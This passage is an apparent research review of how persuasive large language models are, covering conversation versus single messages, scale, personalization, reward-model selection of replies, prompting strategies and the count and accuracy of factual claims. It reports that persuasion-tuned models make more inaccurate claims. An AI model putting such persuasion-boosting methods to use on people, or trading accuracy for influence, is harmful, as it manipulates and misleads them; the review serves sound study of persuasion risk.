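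Neither difference between the two formats was significant. For the stool test, the interval on the chatbot's lead runs from −3.42 to 5.49, so a gain as large as the British one is quite possible. For the colonoscopy, it runs from −4.84 to 2.35, which makes such a gain less plausible. This chatbot also used motivational interviewing. In the British experiments, a similar approach that began by drawing out the person's own views did worse than a plain instruction to persuade, so the trial's results may reflect this style of conversation more than conversation in general.

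*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* measures how persuasive AI is relative to humans. AI did slightly better on this measure in four interactive comparisons than in eight with single messages, but the difference of 0.048 standard deviations was far from statistically significant. Even a large benefit from conversation would not show up in this measure if humans gained as much as AI.

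*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared a chatbot using Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a human campaign video lasting 30 to 60 seconds. Across three policy issues, the video did slightly better on one of two measures of opinion, and the two were practically equal on the other. A video differs from a 200-word text in several ways, so this result doesn't undercut the British comparison. It does show that an advantage over a short written message doesn't imply an advantage over every kind of one-way communication.

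The British result deserves the most weight on the immediate effect. The comparison for GPT-4.5 alone involved about 3,500 people, and conversation's advantage over a single message appeared twice, with different models and issues. The smaller studies are a good reason to doubt that the gain is the same for every topic and kind of conversation.

### Conversations about elections

Opinions about candidates are often harder to change than opinions about a single policy. In *Nature* in 2025, Lin and colleagues reported experiments in which chatbots argued for one side in a national election.

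In an experiment with more than 2,300 Americans before the 2024 US presidential election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. A chatbot arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada (1,530 people) and Poland (2,118 people), the chatbot moved voters who opposed the candidate it argued for by around 10 points.

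These experiments tested dialogue but not fixed AI-written text, so they don't show what conversation added. They are more useful as evidence that an effect measured in one setting may not hold in another. The same basic format produced shifts of 1.5 to 10 points, a far wider range than the gap between a conversation and a message in Britain. One likely reason is that most Americans had already heard nearly everything they would ever hear about Trump, but the countries differed in too many other ways to be sure.

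### Larger models in conversation

The British experiments also give the main evidence on whether larger models gain more from being able to reply. For this analysis, the researchers used 17 models that were not specially trained to persuade. The largest had more than ten thousand times the estimated training compute of the smallest.

The line through all the models, which rises by 1.59 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute, combines two kinds of model. The researchers trained some open models themselves, all on the same 100,000 ordinary conversations. The others had whatever post-training their developers gave them.

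The open models show the effect of scale most cleanly. Their persuasive effect grows by 1.83 pp with each tenfold increase in scale (95% interval 1.42 to 2.25). The smallest, Qwen1.5-0.5B, had an effect of 1.24 pp, barely distinguishable from zero. Qwen1.5-7B reached 5.44 pp, and the largest, a Llama model with 405 billion parameters, reached 8.70 pp.

For the developers' own versions, the slope is 0.32 pp, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. That interval includes the 1.59 pp from the full sample, so it is too wide to show that scale has stopped helping the best models, as is often concluded. In these data, though, scale is a poor guide to persuasiveness among finished products. One version of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.76 pp, compared with 10.51 pp for GPT-4.5 and 9.05 pp for xAI's Grok-3, although both probably took several times as much compute to train. Outsiders can only estimate the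 compute for all three.

Differences in post-training can hide the effect of scale. The researchers tested Qwen1.5-72B twice, once with their own standard post-training and once with its developer's. The parameter count and original training text were the same, but the persuasive effect was 6.26 pp with the researchers' post-training and 8.68 pp with the developer's. The 2.4 pp gap is larger than the gain from ten times the compute. For single messages, a similar comparison of four versions of Llama-2-7B had shown no significant difference. Two comparisons aren't enough to establish a general rule, but post-training could plausibly matter more when a model has to keep up a conversation than when it writes one short text.

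Hackenburg and colleagues use the line through all the models to project further growth. They start from 10.6 percentage points, their figure for the most capable models of the time.

| Training compute | Projected gain | Projected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Most capable models, May 2025 | – | 10.6 pp |
| 10 times as much | 1.59 pp | 12.2 pp |
| 100 times as much | 3.19 pp | 13.8 pp |

These gains are modest for such large investments, and they may be overestimates, because they assume a steady trend and there are hints that it flattens. Between Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-7B, persuasiveness rose by about 3.1 pp per tenfold increase in compute. Between Qwen1.5-7B and the 405-billion-parameter Llama, it rose by only 1.4 pp.

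The researchers checked for this by comparing the straight line with a flexible curve. For the open models, the curve better predicted models left out of the calculation, by 2.48 on a standard score (standard error 1.33). That falls just short of the usual threshold for significance, so they kept the line. When they included the developers' versions, the curve had no advantage. As with single messages, much of the apparent benefit of scale could come from very small models being bad at the task, in which case the slope among the largest models would be lower than the average.

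### Whether scale helps more in conversation

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that scale could increase persuasion more in conversations than in single messages. To check this, we need both slopes in the same units, since the 2.9 percentage points for single messages is per tenfold increase in parameters, not compute.

Converting one into the other depends on what happens to the amount of training text. Compute is proportional to parameters multiplied by text, so there are two simple cases:

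- If the amount of text stays fixed, ten times the parameters means ten times the compute. The slope for messages is then 2.9 pp per tenfold increase in compute.
- If the text grows in step with the parameters, compute grows with their square. Ten times the compute then buys only √10, or about 3.2, times the parameters. This is half a tenfold step on a logarithmic scale, so the slope for messages is about 1.45 pp.

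The fairest figure to compare with these is the 1.83 pp for models with uniform post-training, because nearly all the models in the message experiment also had it. This figure lies between the two cases, so conversation has the steeper slope if text grows with model size and the shallower one if it doesn't.

Measuring both slopes per parameter avoids the conversion. The article lists the parameter count and effect of each of the ten uniformly trained models in the first British experiment. A straight line through these ten points rises by about 2.8 pp for each tenfold increase in parameters, almost exactly the slope for single messages. This fit is cruder than the researchers' own. The same method applied to compute gives 2.2 pp where they estimate 1.83 pp, so the 2.8 pp is probably a little high too. These results show no sign of a much steeper slope in conversation.

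The close match also shouldn't be given too much weight, because the message experiment used American participants, different issues and mostly different models, and the interval for its slope is wide, from 1.5 to 4.3 pp.

If increasing model size adds more persuasion in conversation than in single messages, conversation's lead over messages should grow as models get larger. In the British experiments, the lead was 2.94 pp for GPT-4o and 3.60 pp for GPT-4.5. But the increase of 0.66 pp has a margin of error of about 1.8 pp, and the issues changed between the two experiments. Conversation was clearly more persuasive than a short message, at least straight afterwards, but nobody has yet established that it increases the persuasive gain from scale. Settling the question would take an experiment in which small and large models with the same post-training all write messages and hold conversations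 on the same issues.

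## Whether personalization adds much

An AI that already knows something about a person might choose better arguments for them. Political campaigns use the same idea in microtargeting, sending different messages to different voters based on what they know about them. Microtargeting became notorious after the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used data from 50 million Facebook users to target adverts in the 2016 US election. A language model makes this much cheaper because it can write a separate message for every voter.

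Researchers use "personalization" to mean three things. The first is giving the model facts about the person in advance, such as age, party or current opinion. The second is having the model match its arguments to the person's psychological or moral profile, for instance by appealing to loyalty when someone values it. The third is only that the model responds to what the person types, which happens in every conversation, even if the model starts out knowing nothing about the person.

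Different kinds of personalization are easy to confuse. In their survey's discussion of personalization, Noels and colleagues include a study in which GPT-4 talked to people about conspiracy theories they believed, and their belief fell by about 21%. GPT-4 was responding to what each person said they believed, which is very different from working out which argument suits a 50-year-old Republican.

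### The debates with GPT-4

The claim that personal data makes AI much more persuasive rests largely on one experiment. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, 2025) recruited 900 Americans for short online debates between December 2023 and April 2024.

Each person debated either GPT-4 or another participant. The researchers randomly assigned the side each person would argue and one of 30 topics, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. As a result, many people defended a position they didn't hold. In half the conditions, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Each debate lasted about ten minutes and had an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

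Salvi and colleagues used debates between two humans, neither of whom had personal data about the other, as the comparison group. For each of the other conditions, the table shows how much higher or lower the odds were that a participant came to agree more with their opponent.

| Opponent | Personal data | Change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Yes | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
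| GPT-4 | No | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human | Yes | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

The 81.2% figure combines the effects of two changes, replacing a human opponent with GPT-4 and giving the opponent some personal data. People who cite the figure sometimes overlook the first change. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, for example, presents it as the advantage of a persuader with personal data over one without. That study personalized the persuasive texts in all of its AI conditions, so its results can't show what personalization added.

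Comparing GPT-4 with and without personal data isolates the effect of the data. Dividing the odds ratio with the data (1.812) by the odds ratio without it (1.219) gives 1.487, so the data raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%. The original article reported this difference as statistically significant (P = 0.04) and concluded that GPT-4 with personal data strongly outperformed GPT-4 without it.

That was a calculation error. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) corrected the value to P = 0.07, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. They withdrew the conclusion and now say this comparison can't establish whether personalization gave GPT-4 an additional advantage.

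The change from 0.04 to 0.07 is small, and the evidence was already limited before the correction, with only 150 debates in each of the two GPT-4 groups. The experiment's best estimate is still 48.7%, but the range around it includes both a slight loss and a doubling of the odds, so it is compatible with almost any prior view of personalization.

How GPT-4 used the personal information is also unclear. Salvi and colleagues found no meaningful difference in style between the texts it wrote with and without that information. They suspect that the information changed which issues GPT-4 raised, but they didn't test this. They told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, which left little room for tailoring.

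### What 81% higher odds means

The odds of an outcome are the number of people who have it divided by the number who don't. Suppose half the people who debate a human finish with a rating of 4 or 5 for the opponent's position, so the odds are 1 to 1. Raising the odds by 81.2% makes them 1.812 to 1, which means 64.4% of people would finish with a rating of 4 or 5, an increase of 14.4 percentage points.

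How many extra people this represents depends on the starting share:

| Share after debating a human | Share if the odds are 81.2% higher | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.7% | 3.7 points |
| 20% | 31.2% | 11.2 points |
| 50% | 64.4% | 14.4 points |
| 80% | 87.9% | 7.9 points |

The abstract of the debate study also gives the figure 64.4%, but there it is the share of comparisons (excluding ties) in which GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human. A persuader could win that share of comparisons by tiny margins.

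Salvi and colleagues also ran a simpler analysis of how far opinions moved, which the numbers above don't measure. GPT-4 with personal data shifted ratings 0.36 points further than human opponents did (95% interval 0.12 to 0.60), which is 9% of the four-point distance between the ends of the 1-to-5 scale.

In the human debates, participants tended to move away from their opponent and towards the side they had been told to argue. A percentage increase over a negative change is meaningless, so this also can't be described as 81% more opinion change than a human produces. Perhaps people persuaded themselves of their assigned position while defending it, and GPT-4 with personal data offset more of this than other opponents did. The experiment had no group that skipped the debate, so we can't tell how much of the 0.36 comes from GPT-4's arguments and how much from weaker self-persuasion.

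### Larger tests of personal data

The British conversation experiments compared the same AI with and without personal data, and they did so with far more people. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods:

- They added the participant's initial rating, and the participant's written explanation of it, to the model's instructions.
- They trained models on earlier conversations together with those participants' ratings, explanations and nine demographic and political facts, such as age and party.
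- They gave the same information to a reward model, a second model that predicts how far each candidate reply will shift the person's opinion, so that the persuader could send the most promising one.

Personalization increased the persuasive effect by an average of 0.43 percentage points across methods and experiments (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64). No method added more than 1 percentage point in any experiment. The gain is probably real, but it is about a quarter of the gain the same researchers estimate from ten times the training compute.

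The figure of 0.43 pp may understate the value of knowing about someone, because the AI without personal data could still ask questions during the conversation. People tend to reveal their opinion and their reasons for it in their first message, so the experiments measured the value of having this information a minute or two early.

Single messages avoid this problem because the reader can't reveal anything. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), GPT-4 wrote messages of about 200 words for 8,587 Americans. For most readers, it was given one to nine correct facts about them, such as age, occupation, religion and party. Some readers got a generic message, and a smaller group got one tailored to someone with different attributes. The researchers compared all these readers with people who read nothing.

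| Issue | Correct data | No data | Wrong data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 pp | 6.37 pp | 8.03 pp |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 pp | 11.94 pp | 4.21 pp |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 pp | 8.37 pp | 0.96 pp |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 pp | 1.07 pp | 0.14 pp |
| Weighted average | 4.83 pp | 6.20 pp | 3.12 pp |

On average, the tailored messages did slightly worse than the generic ones, though the difference was not significant (P = 0.23). That P value implies a 95% interval from a loss of about 3.6 pp to a gain of about 0.8 pp, which includes the British estimate of 0.43 pp but excludes a gain of several points. Each additional fact was associated with a gain of 0.13 pp, which was also not significantly different from zero.

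Noels and colleagues argue that the question should be which method helps most, and by how much, rather than whether personalization can help, because a persuader with personal data has strictly more options than one without. This is right about an ideal persuader, which could ignore the data whenever it was useless. But the researchers had instructed GPT-4 to use the data, and its tailored messages on China and NATO were significantly *less* persuasive than its generic ones.

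Hackenburg and Margetts suggest three possible reasons for this, all consistent with the data. The best arguments on an issue may work on nearly everyone. GPT-4 may misrepresent what particular groups believe. Or its post-training may have led it to produce a single average view for each group, so that a message meant for one Democrat is written for a stereotype.

The tailoring may also have been hard to notice. People who read correctly tailored messages were only 4.3 percentage points more likely than those who read generic ones to say the message would appeal most to someone somewhat similar to themselves.

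In the American experiments by Argyle and colleagues, a microtargeted message was not clearly more persuasive than a generic one either.

The psychologists Teeny and Matz objected that a null result from one model does not rule out effective personalization by AI. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, agreed and noted that they had called their result a possible lower bound. They had also suggested in their original article that personalization might do more in dialogue. The British experiments have since tested this with newer models and found that personalization added less than a point.

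### Messages matched to personality or moral values

The results for psychological profiles look more favourable. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* covers seven sub-studies in which ChatGPT wrote messages to match a trait such as extraversion, political orientation or moral outlook. These matched messages influenced attitudes and intended behaviour in consumer marketing, politics and health.

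*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) reports four studies of political adverts tailored to personality. The studies measured how persuasive people found the adverts rather than how far their opinions moved. Noels and colleagues describe the gains from such adverts as small but measurable. A follow-up paper, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025), found that a pop-up warning did not remove the advantage.

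In *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026) ran three studies with 618 people in total. In the first study, matching the message to the reader's personality had limited and inconsistent effects. They then examined how the recommended product or action affected the results.

In a 2026 study in *Scientific Reports*, a chatbot made the same recommendation to everyone but varied the moral language around it, according to an account on the Italian blog beppegrillo.it. The language drew on moral foundations theory, which describes people's moral views in terms of a few basic concerns, such as fairness, loyalty and authority. When the language fitted their values, people were more likely to accept the recommendation and more willing to pay for the recommended service. They also felt the system understood them better. The effect was stronger among people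 with firmer political convictions.

The blog gives no effect sizes, so this result can't be compared with the 0.43 pp figure. More importantly, the comparison was with language that fitted people's values less well. A gap could arise because the matched messages help, because the mismatched ones put people off, or both.

In the microtargeting experiment, the choice of comparison reversed the apparent effect of personalization. Correctly tailored messages scored 1.7 pp higher than messages tailored to the wrong person but 1.4 pp lower than generic ones, though neither difference is significant. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found a similar pattern with appeals for donations. Falsely personalized messages consistently did worst, while correctly personalized ones raised more than generic ones in one study but not in the other.

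The finding about feeling understood should also be interpreted cautiously, because people can warm to a chatbot without acting on its recommendations. In the experiments in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy in conversations about charity, but did not consistently change their donations.

The closest test of moral matching in political conversation was in the British experiments, which included a strategy called moral reframing, where the persuader argues in terms of the listener's own values. Hackenburg and colleagues found that it did significantly worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. But the models had no questionnaire results to work from and may have guessed people's values wrongly.

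Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI help reduce prejudice?*, did use such a questionnaire to tailor GPT-4o's conversations about transgender rights. Their control group had no such conversation, so the average effect combines the benefit of moral matching with the benefit of talking to GPT-4o at all.

Matching the argument to someone's values is also different from arguing for a position they already like. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) had chatbots argue for raising or lowering spending. The researchers read the conversations as showing that people tended to go along with a chatbot whose position suited their values and to resist one whose position didn't. A persuader can exploit this by choosing its audience, but not if it must argue one fixed position to everyone.

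### What could reconcile the results

The debate study and the British experiments seem to conflict mostly because their figures measure different things. The headline figure from the debates compares an AI that had personal data with ordinary people who didn't, and is given in odds. The British figure compares an AI with and without personalization, and is given in percentage points.

The two estimates can be roughly converted to the same units. In the debates, 81.2% higher odds corresponded to a shift of 9% of the scale. If other changes in odds convert at the same rate (on a logarithmic scale), the 48.7% increase in odds from personal data alone corresponds to about 6 points out of 100, with an interval from just below zero to about 12. The British estimate of 0.43 falls inside that interval, so the two experiments are compatible, though the British one is far more precise.

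Researchers have partly tested whether the models had too little information. Giving a model nine demographic facts instead of one made no clear difference, and telling it what people thought and why added no more than 1 pp. A company could still learn much more than this from months of someone's private chats. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study that follows users over time, includes a condition in which the model can draw on earlier conversations. It also describes a trial that varied access to chat history, but mainly to study how relationship-seeking chatbots affect wellbeing and how engaging people find them. No published experiment appears to have measured how much a long chat history adds to a model's persuasive effect on political opinions.

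Nobody seems to have tested directly whether personalization works better for consumer choices than for politics. It's plausible, since someone with no opinion about two insurance policies may be swayed by the wording, while opinions on immigration have been shaped by years of argument. But the ChatGPT studies of psychological matching reported effects in both politics and marketing, which counts against a simple divide. A proper test would use the same model, the same profiles and the same kind of generic message for comparison in both domains.

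The idea that conversation already supplies most of the useful information is also untested. Researchers could test it by comparing how much personal data helps models persuade people in single messages and in conversations on the same issues. If the idea is right, the data should help more in single messages.

The best current estimate for political conversations is that giving an AI someone's opinions and demographics in advance makes it about half a point more persuasive. No comparably precise estimate exists for moral profiles or long personal histories. Pooling the existing studies won't provide one, because the literature review for *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* found only one study that explicitly used personalization.

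## Post-training, prompting and the number of factual claims

Personal data added about half a point to the models' persuasive effect in the British experiments. Further training and a change of instructions each added several times as much, without making any model larger.

Post-training can change a model's persuasiveness about as much as a large increase in compute would be expected to. OpenAI released one version of GPT-4o in August 2024 and an update in March 2025. Hackenburg and colleagues treat the two as equal in scale and attribute the differences between them to post-training. In the third British experiment, the newer version was 3.50 pp more persuasive than the older one, while the researchers' line relating persuasion to compute predicts a gain of 3.19 pp from a hundredfold increase in training compute.

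The two gains are too close to say which is larger. The 3.50 pp figure covers every condition in that experiment, including those in which a second model helped choose the replies. The two versions as OpenAI supplied them had effects of 11.76 and 8.62 pp, a gap of 3.14 pp. The projection is also uncertain, with an interval of roughly 2.1 to 4.3 pp, and the two versions are only assumed to be the same size.

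### Training a model to persuade

OpenAI may not have intended to make GPT-4o more persuasive. In the second British experiment, the researchers tried two methods of deliberately training models to persuade.

The first was imitation. They selected 9,270 highly persuasive conversations from the first experiment and trained models to write replies like the ones in them. The second method used a reward model, in four steps:

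1. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to persuade someone, along with the person's opinion before and after.
2. They trained another copy of GPT-4o to read a conversation up to any given point and predict how far the person's opinion would shift. This copy was the reward model.
3. In new conversations, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies at every turn.
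4. The reward model scored the replies, and the person saw only the one with the highest score.

The persuading model learns nothing from this. It writes the same kinds of replies as before, and the reward model discards most of them. The benefit depends on how much the replies differ and how well the reward model can recognize the good ones. If their persuasiveness follows a bell curve, the gain from choosing among 12 replies is about

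gain = 1.63 × ρ × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the replies' persuasiveness, and ρ is the correlation between the reward model's scores and the replies' actual persuasiveness. The 1.63 is how many standard deviations above the mean the best of 12 random draws is on average. The gain is zero if the replies are all equally persuasive or if the scores are no better than guesses.

The researchers tried both methods, separately and together, on two open Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. The reward model added 2.32 pp to a baseline of 7.3 pp, an improvement of about a third. Imitation added 0.26 pp, which was not significantly different from zero. The researchers found no sign that combining the methods made either one more effective.

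Imitation may have failed because a large change of opinion depends on the person as well as the argument. Some of the 9,270 conversations probably paired an ordinary argument with someone who was easy to persuade, and a model trained on them would learn to make ordinary arguments. The reward model learned from a much larger set of conversations that included unsuccessful ones. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

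In the preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues report that the reward model raised the 8-billion-parameter model's persuasive effect from about 6 to about 9 percentage points. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which took an estimated fifty times as much compute to train. The often-quoted claim that post-training raised persuasiveness "by as much as 51%" presumably refers to this small model, since the average improvement for the two open models was much smaller.

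Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial models. But the small model relied on a version of GPT-4o, trained through OpenAI's own service, as a reward model to score a dozen drafts for every reply. Someone copying the method would need either OpenAI's cooperation or an open reward model that worked as well. They would also need tens of thousands of conversations with measured changes of opinion. The researchers have not released theirs, and in the paper on the contest with expert humans they explain that such transcripts could be used to train persuasive models.

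The same method did much less for commercial models. It made no detectable difference in the second experiment (−0.08 pp) and added 0.80 pp in the third. The weighted average was 0.63 pp, on a baseline of 9.8 pp. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less variation to select from (a smaller σ in the formula). The third experiment also used 20 candidate replies instead of 12, but that raises the multiplier only from 1.63 to 1.87, which is too little to explain the difference between the two experiments.

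A better-designed selection process might achieve more. All the candidates at a given turn followed the same instructions, so the reward model never selected between strategies such as telling a story and citing a statistic. The researchers therefore think their result is probably a lower bound.

### Eight ways of asking a model to persuade

In each British conversation, the model received one of eight instructions at random. The basic one simply told it to be as persuasive as it could. Six others described a particular strategy:

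- **Information:** present plenty of facts and evidence.
- **Deep canvassing:** draw out the person's views at length before arguing.
- **Storytelling:** build the case around personal experiences.
- **Norms:** show that other people agree, especially people who matter to the listener.
- **Moral reframing:** connect the position to the listener's own moral values.
- **Debate:** use rhetorical techniques found in UK parliamentary debates.

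The eighth instruction described all six strategies and let the model use any of them or none.

Asking for facts and evidence worked best, raising the effect from 8.34 to 10.60 pp. In a direct comparison with the basic instruction, it added 2.29 pp (95% interval 1.84 to 2.75), while the next-best instruction added 1.37 pp. Changing the instruction takes almost no extra compute, whereas gaining the same 2.26 pp from scale would take about 26 times the training compute, according to the researchers' fitted line.

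Deep canvassing, like moral reframing, did significantly worse than the basic instruction. This is surprising because human canvassers have durably changed political attitudes in field experiments through long, attentive conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues stress that their result applies only to these strategies as the models carried them out. People may find an AI's sympathy less convincing than a person's. A model that starts by asking questions also has fewer turns left to make its case.

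In the contest with experts, the human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, values or open questions than on facts in 71% of their conversations. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones.

### Counting the claims

Hackenburg and colleagues propose that persuasive AI works largely by making many factual claims. To test this, they had GPT-4o count the checkable claims in the British conversations. On a sample of messages, its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers.

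The researchers compared averages for the eight randomly assigned instructions. Comparing individual conversations would be misleading, because someone interested in a topic might both ask for more facts and be more willing to reconsider. Instructions that produced more claims also tended to produce larger changes of opinion. The correlation was 0.77, but its strength is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99. Each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 pp of persuasion (0.23 to 0.38).

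The newer GPT-4o fits this pattern well. It made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 under the other instructions. The newer GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the two most persuasive models, also gained more from the fact instruction than the older GPT-4o did.

The researchers then extended the analysis to all the randomly assigned conditions, including different models, training methods and instructions. They predicted the average number of claims in each condition, then measured how well those predictions accounted for differences in persuasion. They estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasive effects between conditions, and 75% when only the developers' own versions of models are included.

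"Explains" is meant in the statistical sense here. An instruction to use facts may also lead a model to choose stronger evidence or stay closer to the topic. These improvements would increase along with the number of claims, so the analysis would attribute their effects to the claim count.

The relationship was even closer in the contest with experts, where the logarithm of the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. The figure was almost the same for the human groups alone and the AI groups alone. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference in persuasive effect between AI and human persuaders. The number of claims also predicted persuasive effect better than the number of words did, so message length alone doesn't seem to explain the result.

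These are strong correlations, but they rest on only 13 averages, which hide most of the variation between individual people. The groups also differed in much more than their claim counts. For example, AI persuaders wrote faster and at greater length. When the researchers held an AI to human speed and message length, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 percentage points. However, that test changed several things at once.

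The number of claims explains less of the reward model's effect than is often suggested. On the open models, the reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation and increased persuasion by 2.32 percentage points. At 0.30 points per claim, the additional claims account for only about 0.35 points, or 15% of the gain. If the relationship is logarithmic, early claims matter more, but starting from the British average of 5.6 claims, the slope implied by the speed test would still account for only about 0.7 points. The reward model must also have been selecting for something else, perhaps relevance or clarity.

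Newer models may make more claims without special training. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a newer model made 2.01 claims per message with the same persuasion instruction, compared with an average of 0.70 in the British experiments. The newer model is the obvious explanation, but the study did not compare models under controlled conditions. The difference per conversation is also smaller, because the chatbot sent only about four messages to each person. It made 8.5 claims per conversation, about 50% more than the British average.

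### Why more claims might persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues leave three explanations open. Every claim might add a little weight to the case. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. Or people might treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without evaluating each one.

If people mainly need to hear the right argument, a persuader who could identify it in advance would need only a few claims. The small gains from personalization are some evidence against this explanation, although the models may have been bad at guessing which argument would work. If people instead respond to the number of claims, weak or irrelevant claims should work nearly as well as strong ones.

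A study of conspiracy beliefs provides some evidence on the role of facts. In the first of two experiments in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), 1,290 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed, and GPT-4 tried to talk them out of it. The researchers removed or changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The ordinary version reduced belief by 10.9 points on a 0–100 scale, compared with only 3.8 points when they told GPT-4 to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument.

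This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers assigned the versions at random. But their instruction removed reasoning along with facts, and GPT-4 used far more stories and metaphors instead. The result shows that evidence and argument together matter a great deal, but not how much each contributes.

Another version of the experiment fits less well with the idea that persuasion depends on the number of claims. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4 to be as brief as possible while still being persuasive, it wrote about half as much and made 17.7 claims per conversation instead of 26.2. At the British slope of 0.30 percentage points per claim, the effect should have fallen by about 2.6 points. The estimated effect instead rose by 2.7 points, with an interval from −1.5 to +6.9.

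The predicted loss falls just outside that interval, but the slope comes from British policy debates and may not apply to American conspiracy beliefs. A logarithmic relationship would also predict a smaller loss. Costello and colleagues warn that the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points. Still, the result suggests that a model can drop a third of its claims without losing much persuasiveness, provided it keeps the best ones. GPT-4 had each person's reasons for believing the theory, which probably helped it select which claims to keep.

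The evidence that using facts makes a text more persuasive is therefore stronger than the evidence for using any particular number of them. An experiment could separate the effect of the number of claims from the effect of their quality by giving people texts of equal length with 5, 10 or 20 claims drawn at random from the same pool.

### Changing opinions and prompting action

The instruction that changes opinions most isn't the most effective at getting people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people in the UK. Participants talked with an AI about one of several real petitions, on subjects such as electoral reform and child poverty. They could then sign it by entering their name and email address on a separate page.

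The persuasive conversation increased the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat about a neutral topic. These are shares of people, not points on an agreement scale.

In the first experiment, instructions to use facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, against 0.07 for a mixture of other instructions. Their effects on signing were almost identical, at 12 and 13 percentage points. The second experiment compared eight strategies, and the pattern was clearer:

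| Strategy | Increase in signing |
|---|---|
| Free choice among all the strategies | 23.7 points |
| Planning when, where and how to sign | 21.2 points |
| Building from small commitments to larger ones | 20.6 points |
| Facts about the issue | 16.2 points |

Presenting facts about the issue was among the most effective strategies for changing attitudes. It was the least effective of the eight for getting people to sign, though it still had a substantial effect.

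Hackenburg and colleagues also report that effects on attitudes and on signing were uncorrelated, with a correlation of 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. These figures are very imprecise because there were so few conditions. A correlation of 0.05 from 15 conditions has a 95% interval of roughly −0.5 to 0.5, so a moderate relationship remains possible. The direct comparisons of instructions are better evidence that attitudes and actions respond to different things.

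One possible explanation comes from an exploratory analysis, in which attitudes changed mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while signing increased mostly among those who did. Someone who already wants electoral reform has little need for more facts about it, but may need a reason to sign now. The number of factual claims an AI makes may therefore be a useful guide to how well it wins over doubters, but not to how well it mobilizes supporters.

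### The cost in accuracy

The claims were less accurate when models tried to make more of them. In the British experiments, the instruction to use facts reduced the share of accurate claims for the two most persuasive models:

| Model | Other instructions | Instruction to use facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 82% | 72% |

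The fact instruction lowered the percentage of claims that were accurate, but it roughly doubled the number of accurate claims and multiplied the number of inaccurate ones by four or more. If the newer GPT-4o makes 25 claims with the instruction and 62% are accurate, the listener hears about 15 accurate claims and 10 inaccurate ones. If it makes 10 claims without the instruction and 78% are accurate, the listener hears about 8 accurate and 2 inaccurate.

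Training showed a similar trade-off between persuasion and accuracy. The reward model reduced the open models' share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The newer GPT-4o was 3.50 percentage points more persuasive than the older one, but its accuracy was 12.5 percentage points lower.

Larger models are not reliably more accurate. Among the open models with uniform post-training, the larger ones were more accurate. But in the second experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same as for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. GPT-3.5, a much older model, was about 13 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5's accuracy also differed by 12 to 16 points between the two experiments, even under similar instructions, so comparisons within one experiment are safer than general statements about a model's accuracy.

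Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive options they had tested. They trained a statistical model to predict persuasion from the choice of AI model, instruction, training method and personalization, and used it to pick the 500 conversations with the highest predicted persuasion. They made each prediction without using that conversation's own result. Picking the 500 largest changes of opinion would instead have selected the most easily persuaded people.

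| | Average conversation | Maximum-persuasion estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect, all participants | 9.4 pp | 15.9 pp |
| Persuasive effect, initial opponents | 15.2 pp | 26.1 pp |
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
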